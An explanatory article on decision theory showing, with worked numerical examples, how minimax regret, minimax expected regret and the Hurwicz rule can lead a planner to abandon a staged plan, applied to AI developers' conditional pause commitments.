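# Why regret-based and Hurwicz rules reverse staged plans, and what this means for conditional pauses in AI development

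## What are minimax regret and the Hurwicz rule, and when is a plan reversed?

Minimax regret and the Hurwicz rule are rules for choosing among options when the chooser has no settled probabilities for what may happen. In decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose under uncertainty, the standard rule is to maximize expected utility, which means multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability, adding up the products, and choosing the option with the highest sum. Around 1950, several statisticians and economists proposed rules that don't require probabilities, and these two are among the best known.

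When a choice has stages, both rules can rank a plan first at the start, then rank a different step above the plan's second step when that step is due. This can happen even if the planner's aims haven't changed and, in some cases, even if she has learned nothing new. This matters for AI policy because a conditional pause commitment is a staged plan. It is a promise to stop or slow AI development if a stated condition is met, for instance if a model passes a threshold of dangerous capability and matching safeguards do not exist. A developer who uses one of these rules may have good grounds for making such a promise and later find that the same rule ranks breaking it above keeping it.

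### States, payoffs and plans

A *state* is one way the world might be, specified in every respect that matters to the choice. Exactly one state is true, and the planner does not know which. A *payoff* is a number for how good an outcome is. The rules below compare the sizes of gaps between payoffs, so payoffs must show how much better one outcome is than another, not just which is better.

A *decision tree* shows the points at which the planner acts or learns something, in the order in which she may reach them. A *plan* is fixed at the start and specifies what to do at every point she may reach. In *Minimizing Regret in Dynamic Decision Problems*, Halpern and Leung (2015) model the problem as a one-player game in which nature first sets the state and only the planner moves after that. Once the state is fixed, a plan leads to exactly one outcome, so a plan with many steps can be written as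 a list of payoffs, one for each state. A rule for single choices can therefore also be applied to staged ones.

Suppose an AI developer does not know whether alignment, the task of getting AI systems to pursue the aims people intend, is hard or easy. It has three plans to choose from: pause now, build the next system and then pause, or build that system and carry on without a pause ("build through" in the table).

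| Plan | Payoff if alignment is hard | Payoff if alignment is easy |
|---|---|---|
| Pause now | 60 | 45 |
| Build then pause | 30 | 60 |
| Build through | 0 | 100 |

The numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured these values. They are based on the assumption that an early pause is worth most if alignment is hard, and that any pause loses benefits if alignment is easy. The structure resembles an example by Halpern and Leung, in which a student with an exam in two days can study on both days, play first and study later, or play on both days. In both cases, the first step rules out some options. Once the developer has built the next system, "pause now" is a *forgone option*, a plan that was available at the start but that the planner's own earlier choice has ruled out.

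### Maximin and minimax regret

The statistician Abraham Wald proposed *maximin*, the most cautious of the rules, which picks the plan whose worst payoff is highest. The worst payoffs in the table are 45, 30 and 0, so maximin picks "pause now".

Maximin can be criticized for giving up a large possible gain to secure a tiny one. Suppose one option yields 0 in the first state and 100 in the second, while another yields 1 in both. Maximin selects the second option, and would still do so if it guaranteed only a tiny fraction of 1. In 1951 the American statistician Leonard Savage suggested comparing how far each option falls short of the best option in each state. The first option falls short only in the first state, by 1, while the second falls short only in the second state, by 99, so the first is clearly better by this measure.

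The loss is the option's *regret*. Write u(f, s) for the payoff of plan f in state s, and M for the *menu*, the set of plans against which the planner measures regret. Then

regret of f in s = (highest u(g, s) of any plan g in M) − u(f, s).

*Minimax regret* picks the plan whose largest regret over all states is smallest. In the developer's case the best available payoff is 60 if alignment is hard and 100 if it is easy, which gives these regrets:

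| Plan | Regret if hard | Regret if easy | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause now | 0 | 55 | 55 |
| Build then pause | 30 | 40 | 40 |
| Build through | 60 | 0 | 60 |

Minimax regret therefore selects "build then pause", which is not the best plan in either state but is never very far from the best. This calculation assumes that the developer does not choose by lottery. A lottery that gave "pause now" a chance of 12/23 and "build through" a chance of 11/23 would have an expected regret of about 28.7 in either state, which is lower than the maximum regret of 40 for "build then pause". It seems fair to exclude lotteries for a decision of this kind.

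Minimax regret differs from maximin because a plan's regret depends on the other plans on the menu. Adding or removing a plan can therefore change the regrets of the others.

*Minimax expected regret* is a version of minimax regret for when a planner has several models of the probabilities and no grounds for choosing one. She calculates a plan's expected regret under each model, takes the largest figure as the plan's score, and picks the plan with the lowest score. The rule is equivalent to maximizing expected utility if there is only one model, and to minimax regret if the models include every possible assignment of probabilities to the states.

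Savage (1972) turned against this family of rules in a later edition of *The Foundations of Statistics*, where he counted minimax rules among the "ill-founded" devices of the frequentist school in statistics.

### The Hurwicz rule

Leonid Hurwicz, a Polish-American economist who much later shared a Nobel prize for other work, published his rule in February 1951. It came out as a three-page discussion paper of the Cowles Commission, a research group in economics, according to a history of the rule on the philosophy blog M-Phi, *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020). The *Hurwicz rule* scores a plan by a weighted average of its extremes:

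H(f) = α × (best payoff of f) + (1 − α) × (worst payoff of f).

The number α, between 0 and 1, is the optimism index. At α = 0 the rule is maximin, and at α = 1 it looks only at the best case. (Some textbooks attach α to the worst payoff instead, so it is worth checking which convention an author follows.) The scores of the developer's plans are

- pause now: 45 + 15α
- build then pause: 30 + 30α
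- build through: 100α

"Pause now" has the highest score when α is below 9/17 (about 0.53), and "build through" has the highest score when α is above that. "Build then pause" never ranks first on this menu, because "pause now" outscores it at every α below 1. In other trees, the rule can rank a plan with a later pause first, particularly when the pause depends on a warning.

Hurwicz argued that only an option's best and worst payoffs should count, and he later tidied up the argument with Kenneth Arrow. He asked for a consistent ranking that respects a weak form of dominance (an option with a higher payoff in every state is better) and that does not depend on which state carries which payoff. His last condition was that merging two states should change nothing if each option being compared has the same payoff in both. His reasoning was that someone who knows nothing about the states has no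 reason to treat three states differently from two that cover the same ground. *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* proves, in a simplified form, that under these conditions the payoffs in between cannot affect the ranking.

The Hurwicz rule ignores middle payoffs. If one option pays 0, 10 and 100 in three states and another pays 0, 90 and 100, the second is never worse and is much better in one state, yet both get the same Hurwicz score at every α. *A Generalised Hurwicz Criterion* (2020), a sequel on the same blog, rejects the condition about lumping states together for this reason and gives the middle payoffs some weight.

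In *Games Against Nature*, a RAND memorandum published in 1954, Milnor (1951) compared maximin, minimax regret, the Hurwicz rule and the rule of treating all states as equally likely, and found that each fails at least one of his ten conditions. Minimax regret fails the condition that adding an option must not change the ranking of the existing ones. The Hurwicz rule fails the condition that adding the same amount to every option's payoff in one state must not change the ranking.

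### Reversal and dynamic consistency

A *reversal* occurs when a plan that a rule ranked best at the start is no longer ranked best at a later point where the planner can still carry it out. A rule, together with its way of updating on evidence, is *dynamically consistent* if no reversal ever occurs. *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret* (2013) states the same requirement, that the plan that was optimal beforehand must remain optimal at any later time. A reversal is a change in ranking, and what the planner does about it depends partly on whether she saw it coming.

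A plan can itself prescribe a change of action, so such a change is not necessarily a reversal. Suppose a developer adopts the plan "build, and pause if a test shows a warning sign". If the test shows the sign and the developer stops building, it is following the plan. It would reverse the plan if it kept building because its decision rule now ranked building above pausing. A reversal also requires that the developer can still carry out the plan. If a fire destroys its data centre, the plan fails, but not because the rule now ranks another action higher. If something happens that the decision tree did not include, the developer faces a new decision problem, for which the old plan gave no instructions.

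Many arguments about reversals rely on a further condition called *consequentialism*. The word has a narrower sense in decision trees than in ethics. It means that a choice must depend only on what can still happen, not on forgone options or branches that did not occur. Halpern and Leung report the economist Mark Machina's description, in which the planner keeps only the part of the tree that follows from the point she has reached and applies her original preferences to it. For a regret-based rule, this means the menu at each point should contain only the plans that are still open.

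### Why an expected-utility planner does not reverse

A planner who maximizes expected utility and updates by Bayes' rule can be a consequentialist in this sense and still never reverse a plan. The reason is a short piece of algebra. Let E be something she may learn along the way, with a probability P(E) above zero, and let V stand for expected utility. For any plan f,

V(f) = P(E) × V(f given E) + P(not E) × V(f given not E).

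Suppose that f was the best plan at the start, but that after learning E she finds a better way to go on. Then there was another plan on the original menu, call it f′, which agrees with f everywhere except after E, where it takes the better way. The second term of the sum is the same for both plans, so

V(f′) − V(f) = P(E) × (V(f′ given E) − V(f given E)),

and this is greater than zero. Hence f′ was better than f from the beginning, which contradicts the assumption that f was best. If she learns nothing between two steps, the argument is simpler still, because she compares the remaining plans by the same sums as before.

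In the developer's case, let p be the probability that alignment is hard. "Build then pause" is worth 60 − 30p and "build through" is worth 100 − 100p, so pausing is the better second step exactly when p exceeds 4/7, whether one asks before or after the first step. (At such values "pause now" is better than either. No single p makes "build then pause" the best of the three plans, so in this respect minimax regret and expected utility part ways at the outset.)

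Siniscalchi (2010), in *Dynamic Choice under Ambiguity*, gives an example in which the planner learns something before she acts. An urn holds 90 balls, each amber, blue or green, and someone draws one. If it is green, the planner receives a fixed prize x, which is either 0 or 1. If it is not green, she is told so and then bets on amber or blue, winning 1 if she is right. When she knows the make-up of the urn, planning to bet on amber is worth P(amber) + x × P(green), and planning to bet on blue is worth P(blue) + x × P(green). The green term is the same in both, so it does not affect the comparison. After she learns that the ball is not green, Bayes' rule divides P(amber) and P(blue) by the same number, so she ranks the two bets as she did before, whatever the value of x. Savage's postulate P2, which is central to his theory of expected utility, states roughly that a payoff common to two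 options should not affect their ranking. Siniscalchi shows that dynamic consistency and consequentialism together require this in the example's decision tree.

*When Is Generalized Bayes Bayesian?* (2026) credits the economist Paolo Ghirardato with the converse result, that under the standard axioms of expected utility, Bayesian conditioning is the only dynamically consistent way to update. *Belief Updating without Complete Trust* (2026) gives a version for planners who receive signals. Their preferences before and after a signal are dynamically consistent if and only if their later beliefs are a Bayesian update on some view of how the signals arise. That view may be mistaken, so a dynamically consistent planner can still be wrong about the world.

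The urn also shows how easily the guarantee fails. Suppose that x is 1 and the planner knows only that 30 of the 90 balls are amber. She scores each plan by its lowest expected payoff over all possible make-ups of the urn, which is maximin applied to a set of probability models. At the start, the plan to bet on blue wins if the ball is blue or green, and 60 of the 90 balls are one or the other, so its score is 2/3. The plan to bet on amber wins if the ball is amber or green, and there may be no green balls, so its score is 1/3. She therefore plans to bet on blue.

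Then she hears that the ball is not green. She conditions every model on the news and keeps them all with equal standing, which is called *prior-by-prior updating*. The chance of amber is now at least 1/3, but the chance of blue may be zero because there may be no blue balls, so she bets on amber. She had known this was one of two things she might hear, and she could still have followed her plan's instruction for it.

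## Why does minimax regret abandon a plan that it chose?

A planner using minimax regret can abandon the plan they chose because the menu of options shrinks as they act, or because new information arrives. *Context dependence and consistency in dynamic choice under uncertainty* (Hayashi, 2008) treats these as separate sources of inconsistency. The separation is useful because a shrinking menu can reverse a plan even when the planner has learned nothing. New information alone causes much less inconsistency, at least until probabilities enter the calculation.

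### A menu that shrinks

In the three-plan example, the developer chose "build then pause" because its largest regret, 40, was the lowest on the menu. Suppose the developer has now built the system and knows no more about alignment than before. "Pause now" has become a forgone option. If the developer measures regret only against the plans that are still open, the best available payoff if alignment is hard falls from 60 to 30, and the regrets are as follows:

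| Plan | Regret if hard | Regret if easy | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build then pause | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| Build through | 30 | 0 | 30 |

Minimax regret now ranks "build through" first, so the developer drops the planned pause. If regret is still measured against "pause now" as well, the largest regrets remain 40 and 60, and the developer keeps the planned pause.

Removing "pause now" lowers the regret of both remaining plans by 30 in the hard state. Minimax regret scores each plan only by its largest regret. "Build through" had its largest regret in the hard state, so its score falls from 60 to 30. "Build then pause" had its largest regret in the easy state, where nothing has changed, so its score stays at 40. But the removal doesn't change an expected-utility planner's choice between the two plans, because it lowers their expected regret by the same amount.

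On a menu of two plans, the regret of one is the amount by which the other beats it. Minimax regret therefore selects the plan with the greater advantage in the state that suits it best. Pausing after the build is better by 30 if alignment is hard and worse by 40 if it is easy, so the pause loses. Because there are only two states, a planner who thought them equally likely would make the same choice. The value of "pause now" was decisive in the first comparison but does not affect this one. With the other payoffs unchanged, minimax regret first selects "build then pause" and later drops the pause whenever an immediate pause would yield between 40 and 85 if alignment is hard.

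The option that disappears need not be an attractive one. Hayashi gives an example with three options and two states, in which the planner learns nothing until after her last choice:

| Option | State 1 | State 2 | Largest regret, all three on the menu | Largest regret, f and g only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| g | 4 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| h | −1 | 5 | 5 | n/a |

At the first step the planner either takes h or keeps f and g open. She keeps them open because she plans to choose f, but at the second step she chooses g. Option h has the largest maximum regret of the three, but its payoff of 5 in state 2 gives g a large regret in that state. Once h is no longer available, that regret shrinks and g's maximum regret falls below f's.

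A dinner example in *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret* works the same way. A diner is allergic to either MSG or basil but doesn't know which. All the food at the Italian restaurant contains basil, and the stir-fry at the Chinese restaurant contains MSG. The plan with the lowest maximum regret, 5, is to go to the Chinese restaurant and order plain rice. Once the diner sits down there, the Italian dishes no longer count toward regret. The stir-fry now has a maximum regret of 2 and the rice has 3, so the diner orders the stir-fry.

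These reversals have a common structure, which Hayashi traces to work by the economist Peter Hammond on choice without uncertainty. Suppose a rule selects a from the set {a, b, c} but selects b from {a, b}. If the planner chooses in two steps, first either taking c or keeping a and b open, she keeps them open, intending to take a, and then takes b. Any rule with this menu dependence will therefore reverse a plan in some decision tree if the planner considers only what is still available. Hayashi proves that the result still holds when information arrives between the steps. He also shows that, within a broad class of regret-based rules, a planner who looks only ahead and never reverses must maximize expected utility at every point after the first. If no news comes between the first step and the next, she must do so at the first point too. A regret-minimizer's reversals therefore come from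 menu dependence, and a milder way of adding up regrets would not remove them.

### The student who puts off studying

Halpern and Leung use a shrinking menu to explain procrastination. The exam their student faces may be hard or easy, and she learns nothing about it between the two days. Playing gives her p₁ on the first day and p₂ on the second. If the exam is hard, studying on both days earns her g₁ for doing much better than her classmates, and never studying costs her g₂ for doing much worse. Her payoffs are

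| Plan | Exam hard | Exam easy |
|---|---|---|
| Study on both days | g₁ | 0 |
| Play, then study | p₁ | p₁ |
| Play on both days | p₁ + p₂ − g₂ | p₁ + p₂ |

The example depends on two assumptions. The reward g₁ for excelling in a hard exam is greater than the value of two days of play, but by less than the value of the first day (p₁ + p₂ < g₁ < 2p₁ + p₂). The penalty g₂ for doing badly is greater than the value of the second day of play, but less than twice that value (p₂ < g₂ < 2p₂).

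The best available payoffs are g₁ if the exam is hard and p₁ + p₂ if it is easy. This gives the following largest regrets:

- study on both days: p₁ + p₂
- play, then study: g₁ − p₁
- play on both days: g₁ + g₂ − p₁ − p₂

Under the assumptions, g₁ − p₁ is the smallest of these, so on the first day the student plays and intends to study the next day. By the next morning, she can no longer study on both days. If she leaves that option off the menu, the best payoff in a hard exam is only p₁. Studying now has a maximum regret of p₂, which occurs if the exam is easy, and playing has a maximum regret of g₂ − p₂, which occurs if it is hard. Since g₂ is less than 2p₂, playing has the smaller maximum regret, so she plays again.

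Suppose p₁ and p₂ are both 4, g₁ is 10 and g₂ is 7. On the first day, the largest regret is 8 for studying on both days, 6 for playing and then studying, and 9 for playing on both days, so she plans to play and then study. On the second day, if the forgone option is off the menu, the largest regret is 4 for studying and 3 for playing, so she plays. If the forgone option is still on the menu, the largest regret is 6 for studying and 9 for playing, so she studies.

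The student has no bias toward the present, and her tastes are the same on both days. Putting off the work has lowered the standard by which she judges a further delay, because the outstanding result she could have earned no longer counts as a loss. The developer is in a similar position once it has passed up the early pause. The example shows only that regret could produce procrastination, and whether it does so in actual students is an empirical question.

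### Keeping forgone options on the menu

In both the exam and the developer's case, the planner keeps to her plan if she keeps measuring regret against the options she has given up. Halpern and Leung prove that this always works when she learns nothing. If the menu and her information stay the same, every plan's largest regret stays the same, and only the set of available plans shrinks. A plan that had the lowest largest regret at the start still has the lowest among the remaining plans, provided it is one of them. Halpern and Leung state the result for a more general rule that attaches weights to probability models, so it covers both minimax regret and minimax expected regret.

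The developer can no longer pause before the build, but it can still measure regret against the 60 it might have had. The menu for measuring regret then includes forgone options as well as the plans it can still choose.

Might some other way of measuring regret, one that uses only the remaining plans, do as well? Halpern and Leung rule this out with a pair of decision trees. In each tree the planner first goes left or right. Going right ends the matter, and going left leads to a second choice between left and right. The trees differ only in what the planner would get by going right at the start:

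| Plan | State 1 | State 2 | Largest regret in tree 1 | Largest regret in tree 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left, then left | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1.1 |
| Left, then right | 2.1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Right (tree 1) | 3 | 0 | 2 | n/a |
| Right (tree 2) | 0 | 3 | n/a | 2.1 |

At the start, minimax regret selects "left, then right" in tree 1 and "left, then left" in tree 2. After the first step to the left, the two trees have the same remaining choices and payoffs. A planner who looks only ahead must therefore make the same choice in both, which means abandoning her original plan in one of them. If she recalculates regret using only the two remaining plans, the maximum regret is 1.1 for left and 1 for right, so she goes right and reverses her plan in tree 2. No formula that uses only the remaining payoffs can follow both original plans, because the trees differ only in the value of an option she no longer has.

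This puts the regret-minimizer at odds with consequentialism, which requires her to ignore forgone options. Hayashi keeps consequentialism and accepts the reversals. On his account of regret, an action is wrong in a given state only if some available action would have turned out better, so forgone options don't count. Halpern and Leung reply that people do compare what they have with what they gave up, as when someone considering a new job thinks of the career she might have had. But they accept that ignoring forgone plans can be practical. When there are very many plans, as in choosing a career, it can be easier to discard the bad ones and search the rest, which works better if the discarded plans no longer affect the ranking.

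### News without probabilities

A reversal caused by losing an option can be mistaken for a response to news, because the news often arrives just as the option disappears. In an example from Hayashi, an investor holds a stock. Selling at once yields 0. If the investor waits, the price first rises by 5 or falls by 7. After a rise, it next rises by 14 or falls by 4. After a fall, it next rises by 11 or falls by 9. The investor must sell by the time of this second change.

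An investor using minimax regret plans to hold the stock now, keep holding if the price rises, and sell if it falls. This plan's largest regret is 11. If the price then falls, holding will lead to a total of 4 or −16, while selling fixes the total at −7. When only these two options are compared, the largest regret is 9 for holding and 11 for selling, so the investor holds, contrary to the plan.

The investor abandons the plan because the menu shrinks. With the option of having sold at the start for 0 back on the menu, holding has a largest regret of 16 and selling has 11, so the investor sells as planned. Hayashi, however, offers this as a case in which the news and the shrinking menu act together.

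Nor is this special to the investor's numbers. Suppose that the menu for measuring regret is fixed, the planner uses no probabilities, and the news divides the states into branches E₁, E₂ and so on, here a rise and a fall. Suppose too that she can combine steps freely, so that any way of going on in one branch can go with any way of going on in another. Write R(f) for the largest regret of plan f over all states, and Rᵢ(f) for its largest regret over the states in branch Eᵢ. Since the largest number in a list is the largest of the maxima of its parts,

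R(f) = the highest of R₁(f), R₂(f), and so on.

With a fixed menu, Rᵢ(f) depends only on what f does in branch Eᵢ. In the investor's case, holding scores 4 and selling 14 after a rise, while holding scores 16 and selling 11 after a fall. A plan that begins by waiting scores the higher of its two branch figures, so "hold after a rise, sell after a fall" scores 11, the lowest of all.

Now suppose f was best at the start, but after the news Eᵢ the planner finds a continuation with a lower largest regret in that branch. Let f′ be the plan that follows this continuation in Eᵢ and agrees with f everywhere else. The largest regret is lower in that branch and unchanged in the others, so R(f′) cannot be higher than R(f). It cannot be lower either, because f was best. So f and f′ were tied at the start, and the largest regret of f came from another branch. Learning can therefore reverse a plan only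 if that plan was tied for first place with one that the news would not have reversed in that branch.

Such a tie arises if the gain after a rise in the investor's case is 10 instead of 14. Selling after a rise then has a largest regret of 10, and holding still has 4. Both are below the 11 from selling after a fall, so "sell either way" and "hold after a rise, sell after a fall" tie at 11. If the price rose, an investor who had adopted "sell either way" would find that holding had the lower largest regret. The investor would avoid this by always choosing, among tied plans, one that is best in every branch.

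Under minimax regret, an improvement in one branch does not change a plan's score if the plan's largest regret lies in another branch. Under expected utility, an improvement in any branch with positive probability raises the score. Plain minimax regret allows for every assignment of probabilities, including some that give a branch zero probability, and Hayashi's theorem on consistency under news excludes such assignments.

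The proof also works for maximin, with the worst payoff in place of the largest regret, but not for the Hurwicz rule, because that rule can take a plan's best payoff from one branch and its worst from another.

### News with several probability models

Strict reversals occur when the planner uses minimax expected regret. Suppose a developer will run a safety test on a new model and must decide beforehand whether to pause or continue if the test sounds an alarm. If the alarm is true, pausing is worth 100 and continuing is worth 0. If it is false, these values are swapped. If there is no alarm, both plans are worth 100. The developer has two probability models and no grounds for choosing between them.

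| | Chance of an alarm | Chance that an alarm is true |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Model B | 0.1 | 0.2 |

The plan to pause has a regret of 100 on a false alarm and none otherwise. Under model A, the probability of a false alarm is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, so the plan's expected regret is 20. The plan to continue has a regret of 100 on a true alarm, which has probability 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 under model A, so its expected regret is 30. Under model B, the expected regret is 8 for the plan to pause and 2 for the plan to continue. After an alarm, prior-by-prior updating keeps both models and conditions each on the alarm, so only the probability that the alarm is true still matters.

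| | Model A | Model B | Worst expected regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the test: pause on an alarm | 20 | 8 | 20 |
| Before the test: continue on an alarm | 30 | 2 | 30 |
| After an alarm: pause | 40 | 80 | 80 |
| After an alarm: continue | 60 | 20 | 60 |

Before the test, the developer plans to pause if the alarm sounds. When it does, minimax regret ranks continuing first. Both plans have been available throughout and there was no tie between them, so neither a change in the options nor indifference explains the reversal.

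Minimax regret abandons the plan because an alarm is less likely under model B than under model A. Under each model, a plan's expected regret before the test equals its expected regret after an alarm multiplied by the probability of an alarm. Pausing has an expected regret of 80 under model B after an alarm, but only 8 before the test. Model A's figure of 40 shrinks only to 20. Once the alarm sounds, the regrets are no longer multiplied by these probabilities. Model B's 80 is then the largest regret in the table, so the rule rejects pausing.

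But the alarm was evidence against model B. It was five times as likely under model A, so a developer who had assigned probabilities to the two models would now shift toward A. If it had thought them equally credible, its overall expected regrets before the test would have been 14 for pausing and 16 for continuing. After the alarm, its credence in model A would rise from 1/2 to 5/6, its expected regrets would be about 47 for pausing and 53 for continuing, and it would pause as planned. Prior-by-prior updating makes no such shift, so model B counts as much after the alarm as it did before.

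With the other numbers fixed, the reversal occurs whenever model B assigns an alarm a probability above zero and below 0.375. Even a probability of one in a million would let model B determine the outcome, because a model drops from the set only if it assigned the alarm a probability of zero.

*Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret* gives an extreme example, in which a delivery robot carrying 1,000 cupcakes has fallen down a flight of stairs. Under one model exactly one cupcake is broken, and under the other exactly ten are, with every arrangement equally likely. A passer-by then reports that the first 990 are good, which has a chance of 1 in 100 under the first model and about 1 in 2.6 × 10²³ under the second. Prior-by-prior updating still keeps both models and treats them equally. Halpern and Leung make the same complaint about a coin whose bias could be anything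 from 0.25 to 0.75. A planner who updates prior by prior can toss it 100 times and end with the same range of forecasts for the next toss. One response is likelihood updating, which gives a model less weight the worse it predicted the news.

Grünwald and Halpern (2007), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Updating Sets of Probabilities*, explain reversals of this kind by treating the planner as a player in a game against a bookie, who chooses the probability model that is worst for her. The result depends on how much the bookie knows when he chooses. In the developer's case, a bookie who must choose before the test does best with model A whichever plan he faces, because under model B there will probably be no alarm and so no loss. A bookie who chooses after the alarm can use model B against a pause, because the alarm has already occurred. The developer made its plan against the first bookie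 and reviews it against the second. On this view, its choice changes because it is playing a different game.

Grünwald and Halpern study the minimax criterion in general, and the alarm example does not depend on regret in particular. Since the best available payoff is 100 in every state, a plan's expected payoff is 100 minus its expected regret. A planner who ranked plans by their lowest expected payoff would therefore rank them in the same order and reverse at the same moment, much as the planner with the urn did. *Ambiguity and Partial Bayesian Updating* (2021) describes violations of dynamic consistency as an unavoidable drawback of an updating procedure that can handle any set of models and any news. However, reversals of this kind do not occur if every model gives each piece of news a positive probability and the set is rectangular, meaning that it contains every combination of its forecasts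 of the news with its forecasts after the news. The developer's set is not rectangular, because it has no model in which an alarm is as likely as in A and as unreliable as in B.

### Reversal whatever the news

In the alarm example, the plan fails only if the alarm sounds. *Dynamically Consistent Objective and Subjective Rationality* (2020) points to the stranger possibility that a planner prefers one plan to another beforehand but would reverse that preference whether they learned that some event had occurred or that it had not.

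Two models are enough to make minimax regret abandon a plan it chose. Suppose a developer must decide whether to pause. Pausing scores 100 if a danger is real and 0 if it is not, while continuing scores 0 if the danger is real and 100 if it is not. Before acting, the developer will receive one of two reports, X or Y. Under model C, report X has a 0.9 chance of arriving, and the chance of danger is 0.6 after X and 0.1 after Y. Model D is the same with X and Y swapped.

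Under both models, the overall chance of danger is 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.55. Before the report, pausing therefore has an expected regret of 45 under either model and continuing has 55, so the developer plans to pause. After either report, the chance of danger is 0.6 under one model and 0.1 under the other, so the worst expected regret is 90 for pausing and 60 for continuing. The developer will continue whichever report comes, and could have worked this out beforehand.

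An expected-utility planner cannot get into this position, because her estimate before the report is an average of the estimates she would have after each possible report. The same averaging holds within each of the developer's models, but after either report, the case against pausing comes from the model that gave that report a probability of only 0.1. Halpern and Leung construct a similar example for their student, who plans to play and then study, but prefers to play again whether she learns that the exam will be hard or easy.

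## Why does the Hurwicz rule drop a pause when the warning comes?

The Hurwicz rule scores a plan using only that plan's own best and worst payoffs, so it avoids the menu dependence that makes minimax regret reverse plans. A developer who uses the Hurwicz rule can lose the option of an early pause and still rank the remaining plans as before. But the rule can reverse a plan when the planner learns something, because the news may rule out the state that gave a plan its best or worst payoff and so change the plan's score.

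### A pause that depends on an alarm

Suppose a developer will run a safety test on its next system. The test may give no alarm, a false alarm or a true alarm. The developer has three options: pause now, build the system and pause if the alarm sounds, or build the system and continue whatever happens.

| Plan | No alarm | False alarm | True alarm | Score at α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause now | 55 | 55 | 55 | 55 |
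| Build, pause on alarm | 100 | 20 | 20 | 60 |
| Build through | 100 | 60 | 0 | 50 |

The conditional pause ranks first, so the developer builds the system. This forgoes "pause now", but the other two plans still score 60 and 50. When the alarm sounds, pausing yields 20 in both remaining states, so it scores 20. Continuing yields 60 if the alarm is false and 0 if it is true, so it scores 30. Continuing now ranks first, and the developer drops the pause it had planned for this situation.

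The alarm only removes a state, leaving the payoffs and the optimism index unchanged. In *Dynamic consistency and decision making under vacuous belief*, Giang (2012) treats this as a minimal requirement for updating from complete ignorance: a planner who knew nothing about the relative likelihood of the states still knows nothing about the relative likelihood of those that remain.

Minimax regret also picks the conditional pause in this example, but drops it after the alarm if the developer compares only the two remaining courses. Pausing then has a largest regret of 40, and continuing has 20. If the comparison still includes "pause now", the largest regrets are 40 for pausing and 55 for continuing, so the rule keeps the pause. Including "pause now" doesn't change the Hurwicz rule's choice, because that rule scores pausing at 20 and continuing at 30 either way.

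For other values of α, "pause now" scores 55, the conditional pause scores 20 + 80α, and "build through" scores 100α. A reversal requires three things:

- The conditional pause beats pausing now: 20 + 80α > 55, so α > 0.4375.
- The conditional pause beats building through: 20 + 80α > 100α, so α < 1.
- Continuing beats pausing after the alarm: 60α > 20, so α > 1/3.

The reversal therefore occurs when α is between 0.4375 and 1. A more cautious developer pauses at once and never faces the alarm. If an early pause were worth only 40, the conditional pause would beat it from α = 0.25 upward, and the reversal would occur for α between 1/3 and 1.

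### How an excluded state shapes the plan

At the start, both building plans have a best payoff of 100, which comes from the no-alarm state. The optimism weight α therefore applies to the same payoff in both plans, and only their worst payoffs separate them. Pausing on an alarm has the better worst payoff, 20 against 0, so the developer prefers it for any α below 1, as a maximin planner would.

Once the alarm has sounded, that hope is gone, and the best payoffs are 20 for pausing and 60 for continuing. The developer's optimism now rests on the chance that the alarm is false. Before the test, pausing on an alarm scored 20(1 − α) more than continuing. After the alarm, the difference is 20(1 − α) − 40α. At α = 0.5, pausing goes from 10 ahead to 10 behind.

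Raising the payoff without an alarm thus makes the developer's plan for an alarm more cautious, even though the developer cannot get that payoff once the alarm has sounded. If the payoff were 30 instead of 100, the conditional pause would score 25 at α = 0.5 and building through would score 30, so the developer would rank building through above the conditional pause from the start. It would choose to pause now, which would still score 55.

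A state that is later ruled out can also make a plan too bold. Jaffray and Jeleva (2007), in *Information Processing under Imprecise Risk with the Hurwicz criterion*, give an example with α = 1/2. If an event E does not occur, the planner gets 0. If it does, she chooses between a cautious step that pays 10 or 20 and a bold one that pays 0 or 25. At the start, the worst payoff is 0 whichever step she plans, so the bold plan scores 12.5 and the cautious plan 10. Once E occurs, the cautious step's worst payoff is 10, so it scores 15 and she prefers it. They then change the payoff without E from 0 to 10, and the cautious plan ranks first from the start. A planner who sticks to her original plan will therefore act differently after E because of a payoff she can no longer receive.

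Both kinds of reversal can occur in the same tree. Dubois, Fargier and colleagues (2015), in *Deciding under ignorance*, describe a planner who will reach one of two branches and has a choice in each:

| | Cautious step | Bold step |
|---|---|---|
| Branch 1 | 10 or 20 | 2 or 25 |
| Branch 2 | 1 or 19 | 0 or 24 |

For every α between 0 and 1, the best plan is to be bold in branch 1 and cautious in branch 2. Its payoffs range from 1 to 25, and no other plan has a higher worst or best payoff. In branch 1, however, the planner prefers the cautious step if α is below 8/13, and in branch 2 she prefers the bold step if α is above 1/6. She therefore abandons her plan in both branches if α is between 1/6 and 8/13, and in one branch for any other α strictly between 0 and 1. Dubois and colleagues explain that some aspects of later decisions are at first "drowned in uncertainty" and reappear once the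 earlier uncertainty is resolved.

A plan can also score slightly higher than its closest rival at the start and much lower later. An example in *Sequential decision making under uncertainty* (Fargier and Guillaume, 2018) puts a weight of 0.9 on the best payoff. At the start, the best plan scores 0.904 and its closest rival scores 0.9. At the point where the two plans diverge, the planned step scores 0.684 and the alternative scores 0.864.

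### Why maximin reverses only through ties

Maximin avoids this problem because a plan's worst payoff is the lowest of its worst payoffs in each branch. News can therefore reverse a plan only if that plan was tied for best at the start, as with minimax regret on a fixed menu.

The tree with two branches contains such a tie. At α = 0, the plan to be bold in branch 1 and cautious in branch 2 has a worst payoff of 1, and so does the plan to be cautious in both. A maximin planner who adopted the first plan would abandon it in branch 1, where the cautious step guarantees 10 and the bold one only 2. She can avoid this by adopting the second plan. Fargier and Guillaume note that under both maximin and maximax, which ranks plans only by their best payoff, at least one of the best plans always stays best to the end.

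Fargier and Guillaume trace the difference to weak monotonicity, which means that adding the same further payoffs to two options never reverses their ranking. If a rule has this property, a planner who chooses the best step at each point, working backward from the end of the tree, will arrive at a plan that is also best from the start. Maximin and maximax have the property, but the Hurwicz rule does not. In the alarm example, with α = 0.5, possible payoffs of 60 and 0 score higher than a certain 20, but adding a possible payoff of 100 to both options reverses the order.

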